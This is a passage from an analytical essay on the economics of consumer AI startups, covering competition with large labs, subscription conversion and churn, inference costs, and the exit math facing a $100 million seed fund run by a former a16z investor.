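Meta's record is much less impressive. It could promote its Meta AI app on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp in 2025, but the app ended the year with fewer monthly users than Grok had on its own. In September 2026 Meta tried again with Muse, a personal agent that can run errands such as shopping. Muse had about 250,000 daily users in its first week and more than five million downloads in two countries in under a month. Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, had over 15 million downloads in the same countries in its first 22 days.

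Default placement gets people to try a product once, but it does little to keep them using one they don't want. A large company can, however, afford to keep launching new ones.

### Renting from a rival

Many consumer AI startups rent their models from labs that also sell to consumers. The lab sets the price, decides who gets a new model first, and can see which kinds of use are growing. Cursor, a coding tool that pays Anthropic for models, competes with Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code reached revenue of $1 billion a year within six months, according to Moore and Moore.

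Even without hostile intent, a lab can hurt startups that build on its models. When Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October, it gave the model first to a group of trusted cyber defenders, presumably for good security reasons. A startup that had planned its next release around Google's strongest model would have had to wait.

Competition among the labs makes it less dangerous for startups to depend on them. The a16z Show described ChatGPT in March as 30 times bigger than Claude on the web, but by August it had only about six times as many visits. With several strong suppliers, a startup can switch if one raises prices or cuts it off. Competition also makes models cheaper for startups, as well as improving the free assistants available to consumers. Cursor already supports models from several companies, and OpenRouter's business is connecting developers to different models.

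The four mechanisms reinforce one another. A lab can copy a popular feature, give it away, place it where a billion people will see it and still collect fees from the startup that thought of it. The sceptics' case holds even if some small companies succeed, provided those companies stop growing before they become valuable enough to repay their investors.

### Where the labs have struggled

Moore and Moore, who called the assistant race "winner take most", said in the same review that they had never been more excited about what startups could build. They argued that labs care most about their models and tend to squeeze new ideas into existing products. OpenAI added daily briefings, group chats, a transcriber, shopping research and a study mode to ChatGPT in 2025, but Moore and Moore thought none had truly broken through in use or retention.

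Standalone apps didn't always do better. OpenAI's video app, Sora, had more than 12 million downloads, but Sensor Tower estimated that fewer than 8% of users were still using it after 30 days, compared with more than 30% for top consumer apps. YipitData estimated that under 5% of ChatGPT users had visited the download page for Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Google's Whisk and Doppl drew little interest. But Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents a user uploads, was a hit, more than doubling its web audience in a year.

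The 127 launches in six months make it harder to believe the reviewers' other claim, that labs lack the attention and resources to innovate outside their core business. A better version of the argument is that labs can launch almost anything but maintain only a few of the products they launch.

Some startups have done well right next to a lab's product:

- **Music.** Suno, which turns written prompts into songs, ranks 19th on the web list and seventh by consumer spending, although Google has its own music models.
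- **Video.** HeyGen and Topaz Labs are both on the spending list, despite Sora and Google's Veo.
- **Voice.** ChatGPT has 250 million weekly voice users, yet ElevenLabs is tenth by spending. Plaud, which sells a recording device with a subscription, entered the list at 16th.
- **Health.** OpenEvidence answers medical questions for doctors and is 47th on the web list. By one estimate it reaches 50% to 60% of American doctors. It also sells ads, so it can compete with ChatGPT on price.

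These companies do something narrow for people who care about the result, and several have a distinctive model, a device or specialised content. None of them is a general assistant, and OpenEvidence hardly counts as a consumer company, because its users are professionals at work. The list also includes only survivors. A startup that closed a month after a lab copied it wouldn't appear on any a16z ranking, so these examples can't show how often such startups survive.

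Competition is most open in shopping. Several startups offer personal agents that people can text like a human assistant, and one of them, Instinct, took off on Apple's iMessage in August 2026, a month before Meta released Muse. Instinct's founder, Noah Shinn, says customers spend more than $1 billion a year through the agent, half of it on travel, and that those who buy anything spend an average of $1,300 a month. That works out to only about 64,000 regular buyers, which is believable for a service of its size. But nearly all that money goes to airlines, hotels and shops, and Instinct doesn't yet take a cut.

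Instinct also depends on much larger companies. Apple controls iMessage, and shops can refuse to deal with an agent. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse in less than two weeks, while Shopify, Expedia and others signed agreements to work with agents. If Amazon will block Meta, it could easily block Instinct, though a small agent may escape notice for longer.

Investors can also make money when a startup doesn't stay independent. Cursor gave SpaceX an option to buy it for $60 billion in 2026, according to The Information. A sceptic could count that sale as another product going to a large company, but it would earn Cursor's early backers a very large return. A seed fund could therefore do well even if large companies took most of the consumer market, provided they bought startups instead of copying them.

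### What would separate the two views

Following the startups in a category after a lab enters it would test this argument better than user totals, because ChatGPT could reach two billion people while thousands of small companies prospered around it. Someone would need to list every startup with paying customers on the day of the lab's launch, including those that later close, and track what consumers spend with them over the next two years. The sceptics expect that spending to fall at most of the startups, even if the category grows, while the optimists expect it to hold up wherever the startup's product is clearly better.

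Kim's fund depends on a harder test, whether startups founded after the labs arrive can win paying customers. Midjourney had a following before ChatGPT existed, so its survival is weak evidence of how a company that starts in 2027 would do. Instinct is a closer comparison because it had only a few weeks' lead over Meta. By the autumn of 2027, it should be clear whether customers are still booking their holidays through Instinct.

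## Whether people pay for consumer AI products and keep paying

Instinct takes no cut of what its customers spend, so it can wait to find out what they would pay for the service itself. Most consumer AI companies have to find out sooner. About two-thirds of AI apps earn money only from subscriptions, according to RevenueCat's *State of Subscription Apps 2026* (2026). RevenueCat makes software for handling app subscriptions, and its data cover more than 115,000 apps. Most of these companies depend on how many users subscribe, how much they pay and how long they stay.

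### How many people pay

The best public figures are for ChatGPT. In February 2026 it had over 50 million consumer subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users, according to OpenAI figures in Search Engine Land. Faisal (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that December's total of over 100 million includes business plans, which February's 50 million left out. With business users counted in both months, the total rose by about 70% rather than doubling.

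| ChatGPT | Weekly users | Paying | Share who pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026, consumers only | 900m | 50m | 5.6% |
| February 2026, with business users | 900m | 59m | 6.6% |
| December 2026, with business users | 1.2bn | 100m | 8.3% |

OpenAI hasn't published the December split. If it still has at least 9 million business users, then roughly 90 million consumers pay at most.

PitchBook analysts have used a lower figure. In March, Bellomo and Riccio (2026) wrote in *VC Investment in Consumer AI* that about 5% of roughly 800 million weekly users were paying. In June, Bellomo and Waldock (2026) repeated the 5% figure in *The State of Consumer AI* and argued that such a low rate was holding down what people would pay for any AI product. That argument is weaker now because the share has since risen.

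Bellomo and Riccio also report that 9% of consumers subscribed to more than one assistant in 2025. Only about one ChatGPT user in twenty was paying, so the 9% is almost certainly a share of subscribers rather than of all consumers. The newer figure is 13%, so paying for more than one product seems to be becoming a little more common.

For AI mobile apps in general, Bellomo and Riccio report that 2.8% of users pay. There doesn't seem to be a newer public version of that figure. In RevenueCat's closest equivalent, from 2025, the median AI app turned 2.4% of downloads into paying customers within 35 days, compared with 2.0% for other apps. Among the best performers, AI apps converted a smaller share than other apps, 8.3% compared with 9.8%.

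Even when only a small percentage of downloads lead to a payment, total spending can be large because there are so many downloads. Bellomo and Waldock estimate that people downloaded generative AI apps 3.8 billion times in 2025 and spent $5 billion in them, up from less than $200 million in 2022. That is about $1.30 per download. The spending figure excludes subscriptions bought through websites, and no full-year figure for 2026 exists yet. Olivia Moore of a16z, interviewed for RevenueCat's report, attributes only $3.5 billion of app spending to generative AI, though she may mean the increase over the previous year.

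### What they pay

Moore also says that most consumer subscriptions used to cost no more than about $60 a year, until ChatGPT made $20 a month seem normal. That price is normal for the big assistants, but most apps charge much less. In RevenueCat's data, the most common monthly price is $10, the median is $8, and only a tenth of apps charge more than about $23.

OpenAI is now moving down towards them. It forecast that an $8 plan with advertising would raise its consumer subscribers to 122 million in 2026, according to Muppidi in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*. It expected many people to choose that plan over the $20 one. December's total suggests it will miss the target. Even reaching the target wouldn't necessarily bring in more money. At $20 a month, 50 million subscribers bring in $1 billion a month, while 100 million paying $8 bring in $800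 million.

OpenAI is also adding more to the $20 plan. In December it added "dots", assistants that work in the background and can, for example, notice a rise in someone's internet bill and look for a better deal (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). A startup that charges the usual $10 is now more expensive than OpenAI's cheapest plan and half the price of the $20 plan, which includes a personal agent.

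### How long subscribers stay

People who pay for the leading assistants tend to keep paying. At the end of 2025, 68% of ChatGPT's subscribers and 57% of Gemini's were still paying in their twelfth month, according to YipitData's estimates in Moore and Moore. If subscribers left at a steady rate, ChatGPT would lose about 3% of them a month and Gemini about 5%. These figures are a year old and predate OpenAI's shift to cheaper plans.

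Ordinary AI apps do far worse. RevenueCat compared them with other subscription apps, using subscriptions that mostly began in 2024:

| Median share still subscribed after 12 months | AI apps | Other apps |
|---|---|---|
| Annual plans | 21.1% | 30.7% |
| Monthly plans | 6.1% | 9.5% |
| Weekly plans | 1.2% | 1.7% |

RevenueCat's data is the best independent evidence available. The company handles about 20% of all subscription app revenue, according to PPC Land, and earns money from both AI apps and other apps. Its headline that AI apps "churn 30% faster" is misleading. AI apps' retention on annual plans is about 30% lower, but they lose 79% of annual subscribers compared with 69% for other apps, which is a smaller difference in churn than the headline suggests.

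AI apps may lose more subscribers because of their type and price rather than because they use AI. They make up 61% of photo and video apps and 41% of productivity apps, but only 6% of games, so the comparison is partly between different types of app. Productivity apps as a whole keep only about 23% of their annual subscribers, though that could be partly because so many of them use AI. AI apps also seem to charge more, and across all apps, 36% of subscribers to low-priced annual plans stay for a second year, compared with 23% for high-priced ones. RevenueCat doesn't publish a comparison between AI apps and others of the same type and price, so it's unclear how much of the gap these differences explain.

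About 20% of people who cancel a monthly plan restart it within a year. Among productivity apps, which RevenueCat describes as largely AI apps, the figure is 36%. RevenueCat counts a monthly subscription as retained only if it has renewed enough times to cover the whole year, so someone who cancels in May and returns in September still counts as lost. People may be subscribing when they have a project and cancelling when it's finished. That is better for a company than losing them for good, but it makes next year's revenue hard to predict.

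When Google asks people on its app store why they cancelled, most say that the app cost too much or that they didn't use it enough, and few say that they found a better app. This is at best weak evidence against the idea that large AI companies are taking the startups' customers, because someone who has started doing the same job in ChatGPT could honestly answer "not enough usage".

### Fast growth with high churn

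In June 2025, investors at a16z published much more favorable numbers in *What “Working” Means in the Era of AI Apps* (Moore and Andrusko, 2025). They reported that the median consumer AI company reached $4.2 million of ARR in its first year and raised a Series A within eight months. The median company selling to businesses reached a little over $2 million of ARR.

These were companies that a16z had "spent significant time with". A venture firm doesn't spend significant time with a startup that looks hopeless, so the sample had already excluded most of the failures. A third of the consumer companies had also raised substantial money to train their own models, which few new startups can do. By contrast, the median app in RevenueCat's data was earning about $72 a month a year after launch. The a16z median of $4.2 million in ARR is $350,000 a month, nearly 5,000 times as much. Only 4.6% of new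 apps reached $10,000 a month within two years.

RevenueCat's sample understates Kim's prospects because it includes many weekend projects that would never seek venture money. The a16z sample overstates them because it includes only companies that already have enough revenue to qualify, and a seed investor has to choose companies before they reach that point.

Moore and Andrusko found that AI companies converted fewer users into paying customers than older consumer companies but kept their subscribers "just as well". RevenueCat found that AI apps converted slightly more users and kept fewer. The most likely reason for the difference is that they studied different companies. Investors pick startups partly for good retention, so good retention among the startups they pick isn't surprising. Moore and Andrusko also acknowledge that a company raising a Series A often has no more than 12 months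 of retention data.

A company can reach $4.2 million of ARR while losing customers very quickly. Suppose a startup charges $10 a month, and each month it signs up 7,500 new subscribers and loses 20% of its existing ones, close to the average rate implied by RevenueCat's figure for monthly AI plans. After a year it has about 35,000 subscribers and $4.2 million of ARR, but 55,000 of the 90,000 people who signed up have left.

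If the publicity then stops and nobody new subscribes, about 2,400 of those 35,000 people will still be paying a year later, and ARR will be below $300,000. With ChatGPT's retention, nearly 24,000 would still be paying, and ARR would be about $2.9 million. An investor looking only at revenue on the anniversary couldn't tell these two companies apart.

The startup has to replace 7,000 subscribers a month to keep its total steady. If 2.4% of downloads turn into subscriptions, that takes about 290,000 downloads a month. As the company grows, it needs more new people to replace the ones who leave, and eventually it runs out of people curious enough to try it.

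New models can make this harder to see. Moore and Andrusko found that revenue at many consumer companies jumped after a model release and could then flatten until the next one. A company that calculates its ARR just after a jump is projecting its best month over a whole year. The figure Kim mentioned, $2 million of ARR in ten days, is even weaker evidence that customers will keep paying, because no monthly subscriber has had to renew by then.

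### What a subscriber is worth

Once an ordinary app is built, a subscription to it is almost pure profit, but the maker of an AI app also has to pay for the computing behind each answer, known as the inference cost. A startup that rents its model usually pays for each token, a chunk of text often shorter than a word, in both the user's request and the reply. A subscriber who has stopped using the app adds no inference cost, but one who makes long videos every day might cost more than the monthly price.

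Phil Carter, an adviser quoted in RevenueCat's report, says that many AI apps have responded by giving less away, shortening free trials and pushing people towards annual plans. Anish Acharya, a general partner at a16z, has suggested that inference could be a bigger threat to consumer founders than competition, according to the summary of a16z's *Network Effects, AI Costs, and the Future of Consumer Investing* (2026).

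An illustrative example shows how these costs combine with churn. An app charges $10 a month. The app store takes 30%, or $3, and inference costs another $3, which leaves

$10 − $3 − $3 = $4 a month.

Suppose 10% of subscribers leave each month. Everyone pays for the first month, 90% pay for the second, 81% for the third and so on. The average number of payments is

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / 0.10 = 10.

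A subscriber is therefore worth 10 × $4 = $40. If 2.8% of the people who download the app subscribe, the average download is worth 0.028 × $40 = $1.12, before subtracting the cost of people who never pay.

The next table shows the value of a download at other churn rates and inference costs, with the price, store fee and conversion rate unchanged.

| Monthly churn | Average payments | Inference at $5 a month | At $3 | At $1 |
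|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | $1.12 | $2.24 | $3.36 |
| 10% | 10 | $0.56 | $1.12 | $1.68 |
| 20% | 5 | $0.28 | $0.56 | $0.84 |

Halving churn doubles the value of a download, while cutting inference costs from $3 to $1 raises it by only half. Cheaper models can't make up for high churn. At 20% churn, a download would be worth just $0.98 even if inference were free, which is less than in the original example.

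The startup may not keep the savings either. Bellomo and Riccio expect falling token prices to help margins somewhat, but every competitor gets the same discount and can use it to cut prices. Users also come to expect the newest model and longer tasks, which use more tokens.

The $1.12 also has to cover advertising, salaries, the cost of building the app, and computing for people who never subscribe, who are about 97 of every 100 who download it. If each of them used 50 cents of computing before losing interest, about 63 cents would be left for the other costs. At $1.15 each, nothing would be left.

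Assuming steady 10% monthly churn is also generous. At that rate, 28% of subscribers would remain after a year, compared with 6.1% on monthly plans at the median AI app. Churn is also highest at the start. RevenueCat's figures for all apps suggest that about 55% of monthly subscribers renew once, 70% of those renew a second time, and roughly 77% of those renew a third time. If 80% renew each month after that, the average subscriber makes 3.4 payments, and a download is worth 38 cents.

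A startup can improve these numbers without making its users more loyal. It can sell through its own website and avoid most of the store's 30% fee, as ChatGPT's rivals and many successful apps do for at least some customers. In RevenueCat's top revenue tier, 41% of apps had some web revenue in 2025. It can also sell annual plans and collect the cash at once, but the most common annual price is $30, which leaves $21 after the store fee. A customer who used $3 of computing a month would cost $36 over the year, so the company would need many customers to lose interest after paying.

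RevenueCat found that the median AI app makes $30.16 from each paying customer in the first year, 41% more than the $21.37 at other apps, despite weaker retention. But that figure doesn't subtract inference costs, which at $3 a month would use up the $8.79 difference in less than three months.

### Plans above $100 a month

Much higher prices change the economics of consumer AI. Bellomo and Waldock sorted 297 consumer AI companies by monthly price and found that 57 (19%) charged more than $100. OpenAI had a $200 plan and Perplexity had one at $167. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a $500 plan, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*.

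The 19% is a share of companies, so it doesn't show how many people pay these prices. Data on Claude gives a better indication, with 7.3% of its paying consumers on plans costing $100 or more. If the rest each paid $20, that 7.3% would provide more than a quarter of the revenue.

High prices also help explain how a company can lose many customers without losing revenue. If 100 people each pay $20 a month, the company takes in $2,000 a month. A year later, 40 have left, but 12 of the remaining 60 have moved to a $100 plan. The company now takes in $2,160 a month, so its revenue retention is 108% even though its customer retention is 60%. Bellomo and Waldock report that some consumer AI companies now have revenue retention above 100%, which used to be a feature of business software. A founder who quotes revenue retention should also be able to say how many of the original customers are left.

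The buyers seem to be mostly professionals. Bellomo and Waldock describe them as higher-income people who use AI for productive work, and think the most promising expensive products are tools for coding, law and finance that replace professional services. Someone who saves five hours of paid work a month can easily justify $200. Few people would spend that on entertainment, and Bellomo and Riccio expect few apps outside the market leaders to sustain such prices.

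These people still count as consumers if they buy the plan themselves. No public figure seems to exist for how many get the money back from an employer or deduct it as a business expense. If many do, the most lucrative part of consumer AI depends on work budgets rather than household ones. Kim's interest in prosumer products would then make financial sense, but the success of those products would be weak evidence that the general public will pay small companies for AI.

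## What a $100 million early-stage fund has to achieve

Kim's fund could do well even if the general public never gets used to paying small companies for AI. It would need one or two of its companies to become very valuable, and it would need to own a decent share of them when they exit. PitchBook's published data on prices, failures and exits allow a rough estimate of what that takes.

### Cheap or unpopular

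Four companies accounted for nearly all the growth in consumer AI investment in 2025. Bellomo and Riccio counted $89 billion across 668 deals, 72.5% more money than in 2024. Without OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Waymo (Alphabet's robotaxi company), the total falls to $17.5 billion across 658 deals, up 3.6%. Press accounts of Kim's fund give the lower total but leave Waymo off the list of exclusions. The four companies' ten deals took four-fifths of the money. Almost 95% of the $89 billion went into late rounds, which leaves around $5 billion for companies at the stage where Kim would invest. There were fewer seed deals than in 2024, and their valuations were 15.2% lower.

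*Mind the Gap* (Bellomo and Hu, 2026) estimated that early-stage consumer AI founders sought $4.18 for every dollar invested in the second quarter of 2026, compared with a ten-year average of $1.80. Late-stage founders sought only about 40 cents per dollar. Deal terms also moved in investors' favour. PitchBook's early-stage score for terms such as how investors share in the proceeds of a sale passed 80 in both of the first two quarters of 2026, which it had never done before. Its ten-year median is 50.9. Bellomo and Hu advise LPs to move money towards seed and Series A funds.

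The ratio would be the same if most of the startups weren't worth backing, though it would still help Kim's pitch to backers. Suppose 100 startups each want $4 million and investors think only 24 of them are worth backing. They invest $96 million against the $400 million sought, a ratio of about 4.2. Those 24 may have turned investors away and set their own price. Kim could get excellent terms from the other 76, but that wouldn't help him if they aren't worth backing.

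Consumer AI valuations don't look distressed. In Bellomo and Waldock's data, the median consumer AI seed round in 2025 had a pre-money valuation of $17 million, up from $5 million in 2016. The median for all American startups in early 2026 was $18.4 million, according to GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* (2026). The two medians cover different places and dates, but a gap of 8% is small for a market in which investors are said to have all the power. Investors are still keen on young AI companies in general, though consumer companies seem to be the exception. The *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly report by PitchBook and the American venture trade association, shows early-stage AI startups getting much better terms than other startups.

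Founders are leaving the field as well. Early-stage consumer AI companies are on course to seek $3.2 billion in 2026, 39.5% less than a year earlier. Only about 6% of the startups in the 2026 groups at Y Combinator, the best-known startup training programme, are consumer companies. A contrarian would welcome that, since fewer startups will be chasing the same idea, but it could also mean that ChatGPT has deterred talented founders from building consumer products.

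When a16z added money to its growth fund in 2026, it wrote that consumer AI "is barely even a thing yet", with a partial exception for ChatGPT. It expects the field to be transformational "when the time is right". A firm that raises new funds every couple of years can invest early and still have money when that time comes, but Kim would have to spend most of his first fund within three to five years.

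The buyer's market may already be weakening in some categories. *Where to Allocate in Consumer AI*, a November 2026 note whose abstract appears on PitchBook's *AI* page, highlights robots, app development and multimedia generation, and weighs "rising entry prices" against the exit a fund needs. Kim knows the last two categories well, but app-building companies raised $916 million in 15 deals in the year covered by Bellomo and Waldock, an average of $61 million per deal. One investment of that size would use most of his fund, so he would have to invest in these companies well before they raised rounds that large.

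Ordinary consumer AI startups are probably cheap for good reasons, and the ones Kim wants will have other offers.

### Failures and returns

Bellomo and Waldock found that 16.1% of consumer AI companies with seed funding failed, and that the failures had received 34.8% of the seed money. The typical failed seed round was about the same size as the typical successful one, $3.9 million against $3.7 million. The averages were very different, at $11.7 million and $4.2 million, because a few enormous rounds went wrong. The averages account for the whole gap:

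(0.161 × 11.7) ÷ (0.161 × 11.7 + 0.839 × 4.2) = 0.348.

They recommend small seed cheques followed by large investments at Series B, where 97.1% of companies survived. Kim could easily write small seed cheques, but large Series B investments would be harder because the median successful round was $20.2 million, about a quarter of what a $100 million fund has to invest. The figures also don't prove that too much money makes startups fail. A company making robots needs more cash than one making a photo app, and it may be more likely to fail for reasons unrelated to the size of its seed round.

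The return figures look spectacular:

| Round | Annualised return | Total paid out | Top exit's share of payouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 93.4% | $9.6bn | 85.6% |
| Series A | 69.7% | $23.5bn | 38.8% |
| Series B | 63.5% | $18.5bn | 31.7% |
| Series C | 49.8% | $18.7bn | 27.5% |
| Series D and later | 22.3% | $66.0bn | 26.8% |

The last column comes from a chart, but the text of the same report gives the top deal's share as 100% for both seed and Series A, and 99.8% for Series B. Rounding can't explain differences that large, so at least one set of numbers is wrong or measures something else. If the chart is right, all other seed exits combined paid out about $1.4 billion. With either set of numbers, the 93.4% mostly reflects one company's performance, and a fund that missed that company would have had very different returns over the decade.

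LPs should not expect a seed fund to return 93.4% a year, which would turn $1 into $27 in five years. American venture funds as a whole returned 8% a year over the last five years, according to Foley's *What the Q2 2026 PitchBook data means for founders* (2026), a law firm partner's account of PitchBook's fund data. At that rate, $1 grows to $1.47. Fees explain some of the difference, but nowhere near all of it. Figures for individual deals probably overrepresent companies that have already sold or listed, and great companies tend to get there sooner. A startup that has stopped growing but hasn't closed may count as neither an exit nor a failure, which would also help explain the low failure rate of 16.1% for seed companies.

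### The sums for a $100 million fund

Kim hasn't said how many companies he wants to back or how large his cheques will be, so any calculation needs some assumptions. If the fund charges 2% a year for ten years, fees take $20 million and leave $80 million, enough for forty cheques of $2 million. (Many funds cut the fee in later years or reinvest early proceeds, so this is slightly harsh.)

Each cheque goes into a typical seed round, $3.7 million at a pre-money valuation of $17 million. The post-money valuation is $20.7 million, and the fund owns

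2 ÷ 20.7 = 9.7%.

Bellomo and Waldock's medians give a realistic idea of the dilution that follows. In 2025, new investors bought 20.8% of a consumer AI company at Series A, 14.3% at Series B, 10.7% at Series C and 6.2% in a later round. An early investor who sat out all four would keep

0.792 × 0.857 × 0.893 × 0.938 = 0.569

of the original stake, or about 5.5% of the company. Companies also issue shares to employees, and a successful one may raise money more than four times. It's safer to assume that the stake halves, to about 4.8%.

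Many seed investors aim to return three times their LPs' money. For Kim's LPs that means receiving $300 million, a profit of $200 million. With a 20% carry, the LPs' share is only 80% of the fund's profit, so the fund has to make $250 million on top of the original $100 million. It needs $350 million in all, and at a 4.8% stake its companies must be worth a combined

$350 million ÷ 0.048 = $7.3 billion

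when they sell or list.

| LPs get back | The fund must receive | Combined exit value at a 4.8% stake |
|---|---|---|
| Their money | $100m | $2.1bn |
| Twice their money | $225m | $4.7bn |
| Three times their money | $350m | $7.3bn |

Kim's fund needs more than $2 billion of exits before anyone makes a profit. Tripling the money would be a good but not unheard-of result. If the average dollar is invested for seven and a half years, tripling it means a return of about 16% a year, twice the five-year figure in Foley's account. At 8% a year, the LPs would get back about 1.8 times what they put in.

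One company could supply the whole $7.3 billion, or fifteen could sell for a little under $500 million each. Bellomo and Riccio counted $26.4 billion in consumer AI exits across 62 deals in 2025, including companies backed by private equity. The total was below $9 billion in each of the previous three years. Even an investor who picks well can fall short if the fund's companies have to exit in weak years. If Kim's exits were spread evenly over five years, his forty companies would have to account for about 6% of the exit value in a year like 2025, and at least 16% in a year like 2023.

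LPs may also worry that all the value is in companies Kim can't invest in. Bellomo and Waldock valued consumer AI unicorns (private companies worth at least $1 billion) at $1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. The top ten accounted for 79.4% of that, up from 61.7% a year earlier. They call the class "functionally a bet on 10 companies" and tell LPs to check whether a GP has access to those ten.

That test is too strict for a fund this small. The remaining fifth of the value, about $290 billion by last reported valuations, is spread across 77 companies, an average of about $3.7 billion each. A 4.8% stake in an average one would be worth almost $180 million, more than enough to pay back Kim's whole fund. There are 87 of these unicorns among the some 3,100 consumer-facing AI companies PitchBook counts, or roughly one in 36. By that crude measure, 40 random investments might include one. But it would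 more likely be worth $1 billion than $3.7 billion, and at $1 billion a 4.8% stake would bring in $48 million. Some valuations are also out of date, and PitchBook estimates that only 69 of the 87 are still worth $1 billion.

Kim could lower the bar by buying more of each company. If he took the entire $3.7 million round, the fund would own 17.9% at the start and about 8.9% at the exit, and the combined value it needed would fall to $3.9 billion. But the money would run out after 21 companies. Suppose, generously, that 1% of seed companies reach $7.3 billion, and that companies half as valuable are twice as common. The chance that forty small cheques include at least one company big enough to triple the fund is

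1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%.

With 21 larger cheques, about 1.9% of companies clear the lower bar, and the chance is

1 − 0.981²¹ ≈ 33%.

Under those assumptions, the combined exit value Kim needs depends heavily on the valuations at which he invests, but not on whether he spreads his money or concentrates it. If he invests at pre-money valuations of $50 million rather than $17 million, a $2 million cheque in the same size of round buys 3.7%, which dilution reduces to about 1.9%. The combined exit value he needs then rises to almost $19 billion. Investors who wait for evidence of momentum, as Kim did at a16z, usually pay higher valuations.

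### The same target at $1.7 billion

Kim's old firm has been raising far larger funds than his. *New Funds, New Era* (Horowitz, 2024) announced $7.2 billion of new money, and less than two years later *Why Are We Here?* (Horowitz, 2026) announced more than twice that amount. In the firm's fund names, "infrastructure" means the technology other software runs on, and "American Dynamism" means defence, manufacturing and similar national projects.

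| a16z fund | April 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | $3.75bn | $6.75bn |
| Infrastructure | $1.25bn | $1.7bn |
| Apps | $1bn | $1.7bn |
| American Dynamism | $600m | $1.18bn |
| Games | $600m | none listed |
| Bio and health | none listed | $700m |
| Other venture strategies | none listed | $3bn |
| Total | $7.2bn | $15bn |

The growth fund later rose to $8.5 billion, but the Apps fund is the closest comparison to Kim's. If it charged the same fees and aimed to triple its LPs' money, it would have $1.36 billion to invest and would need to receive $5.95 billion from exits. With 4.8% stakes, its companies' exits would have to total $124 billion. It would also have to make 680 investments of $2 million each, and no firm would run a fund that way. If the fund led rounds and bought more shares later, it might own 15% of its companies when they exit. The exits would then have to total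 about $40 billion, one and a half times the value of all consumer AI exits in 2025. Only part of that has to come from consumer AI, because the fund also backs business software.

A $500 million sale would therefore matter much more to Kim's fund than to the larger one. Kim's fund would receive $24 million for its 4.8% stake, almost a quarter of the money he raised. The larger fund would receive $75 million for its 15%, or 4.4% of what it raised. An a16z partner who spent years on that company would have barely changed the fund's results.

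### Who buys the companies

Corporate buyers account for 54% of consumer AI exits, compared with 30% across venture capital. Acquisitions of consumer AI companies rose from 20 in 2023 to 25 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, and Bellomo and Waldock name ByteDance, Meta and DoorDash among the buyers. The large companies that threaten Kim's startups are therefore also their most likely buyers. They may want a startup's users or revenue, but sometimes they only want its staff, and they don't need to pay $500 million for a small team of engineers.

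Seed investors can also get less than their percentage suggests. Foley reports that the median company exiting for more than $500 million has raised $323.7 million on the way, double the figure of ten years ago, while exit prices have barely changed. Later investors usually have the right to take their money back before anyone else gets paid. Suppose the last investors put in $200 million for 20% of a company that then sells for $500 million. Their 20% would be worth $100 million, so they take back the $200 million instead. The other shareholders divide $300 million, and the seed fund with 4.8% of the company gets

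(4.8 ÷ 80) × $300 million = $18 million,

not $24 million. A startup that never needed much money would avoid this problem.

Listings pay better when they happen, but NVCA (2026) counted just 18 American venture-backed listings in the third quarter of 2026, while 992 unicorns were still private. According to Stanford, Zheng and Gao (2026) in the *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor*, SpaceX's $1.7 trillion listing in June was worth more than all the exits of the previous decade combined, but without it the second quarter would have been about as lean as the ones before. Anthropic has since filed to list. Bellomo and Hu expect its listing and OpenAI's to make consumer AI look healthier than it is.

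A listing doesn't guarantee a good price for early investors either, because they usually have to wait some months before they can sell. Bellomo and Waldock tracked seven recent listings from their first day's closing price to the end of February 2026. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, almost doubled. Circle was flat, and the other five fell 40% to 75%, with the design company Figma falling the most.

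The other way to get cash is a secondary sale, in which an investor sells its shares to another investor while the company stays private. According to NVCA's 2026 yearbook, these sales returned nearly as much money as exits did in 2025. They suit a small fund, which can sell to a growth investor instead of waiting ten years for a listing. But buyers often pay less than the headline valuation, and less famous startups may not attract a buyer at all. *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026) reports that companies that last raised money in 2021 trade at a 59.1% discount in these sales. In March, thirteen of the most valuable consumer companies traded at a median discount of 9%. Notion was 21% below its last valuation and Perplexity 14% below, while Canva was 12% above.

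### Small funds and large ones

Recent public figures that separate venture returns by fund size, and so could show whether small funds do better, are hard to find. PitchBook's *Fund Performance* page lists a July 2026 article on data showing that big private equity managers underperform smaller ones. That may not hold for venture capital, because private equity firms mostly buy mature companies, often with borrowed money. Three days later, the same page listed an article arguing that AI could make a few venture firms massive winners.

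The available figures cover the whole industry. Foley's account gives a one-year return of 17.1%, mostly from higher valuations on paper, and only 5.7% a year over three years. Among the newest funds, the median one is worth less than its LPs put in, while the top tenth show huge paper gains, and the gap between them is the widest since the dot-com era. The poor median isn't alarming by itself, because funds nearly always start out below cost, paying fees before their companies have had time to grow. But the wide gap makes an LP's choice of manager matter a great deal, and LPs have the least evidence for judging a manager who is raising a first fund.

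The best argument for a small fund is that a $24 million result matters to it. Its manager's incentives are also better. A 2% fee gives the manager of a $1.7 billion fund $34 million a year. Kim would get $2 million before costs, so he would only become rich through the carry. PitchBook's *Q3 2025 Quantitative Perspectives* (2025) says that early deals have more risk but more upside, while investors who arrive at Series D or later need exceptionally large exits. Bellomo and Waldock calculate that an investor who buys 6% of a $5 billion company needs it to exit for over $15 billion to double their money after typical dilution.

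Large firms respond by investing early as well. In the second quarter of 2026, a16z made 32 seed or pre-seed investments in American companies, according to Stanford and colleagues. That is nearly as many as the forty the example fund makes in its whole life. a16z also made 31 early-stage investments, more than any other firm.

A firm like that uses a seed cheque to get close to the founders, so that it can put $50 million or $500 million into later rounds if the company takes off. Two million dollars is about 0.1% of the Apps fund, so overpaying hardly matters. Kim, by contrast, has to make his profit on the first cheque. When both want the same startup, a16z can rationally pay more than he can, and Foley thinks this "guts the case" for separate seed funds.

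Kim can still offer founders an advantage in that contest. If a16z makes a small seed investment and then declines to lead the next round, other investors will wonder whether it knows of a problem. They won't wonder this about a $100 million fund, because they don't expect it to lead a Series B. Foley also points out that a giant firm can end up with several of its funds invested in one company at different prices, which gives those funds different interests when the company is sold.

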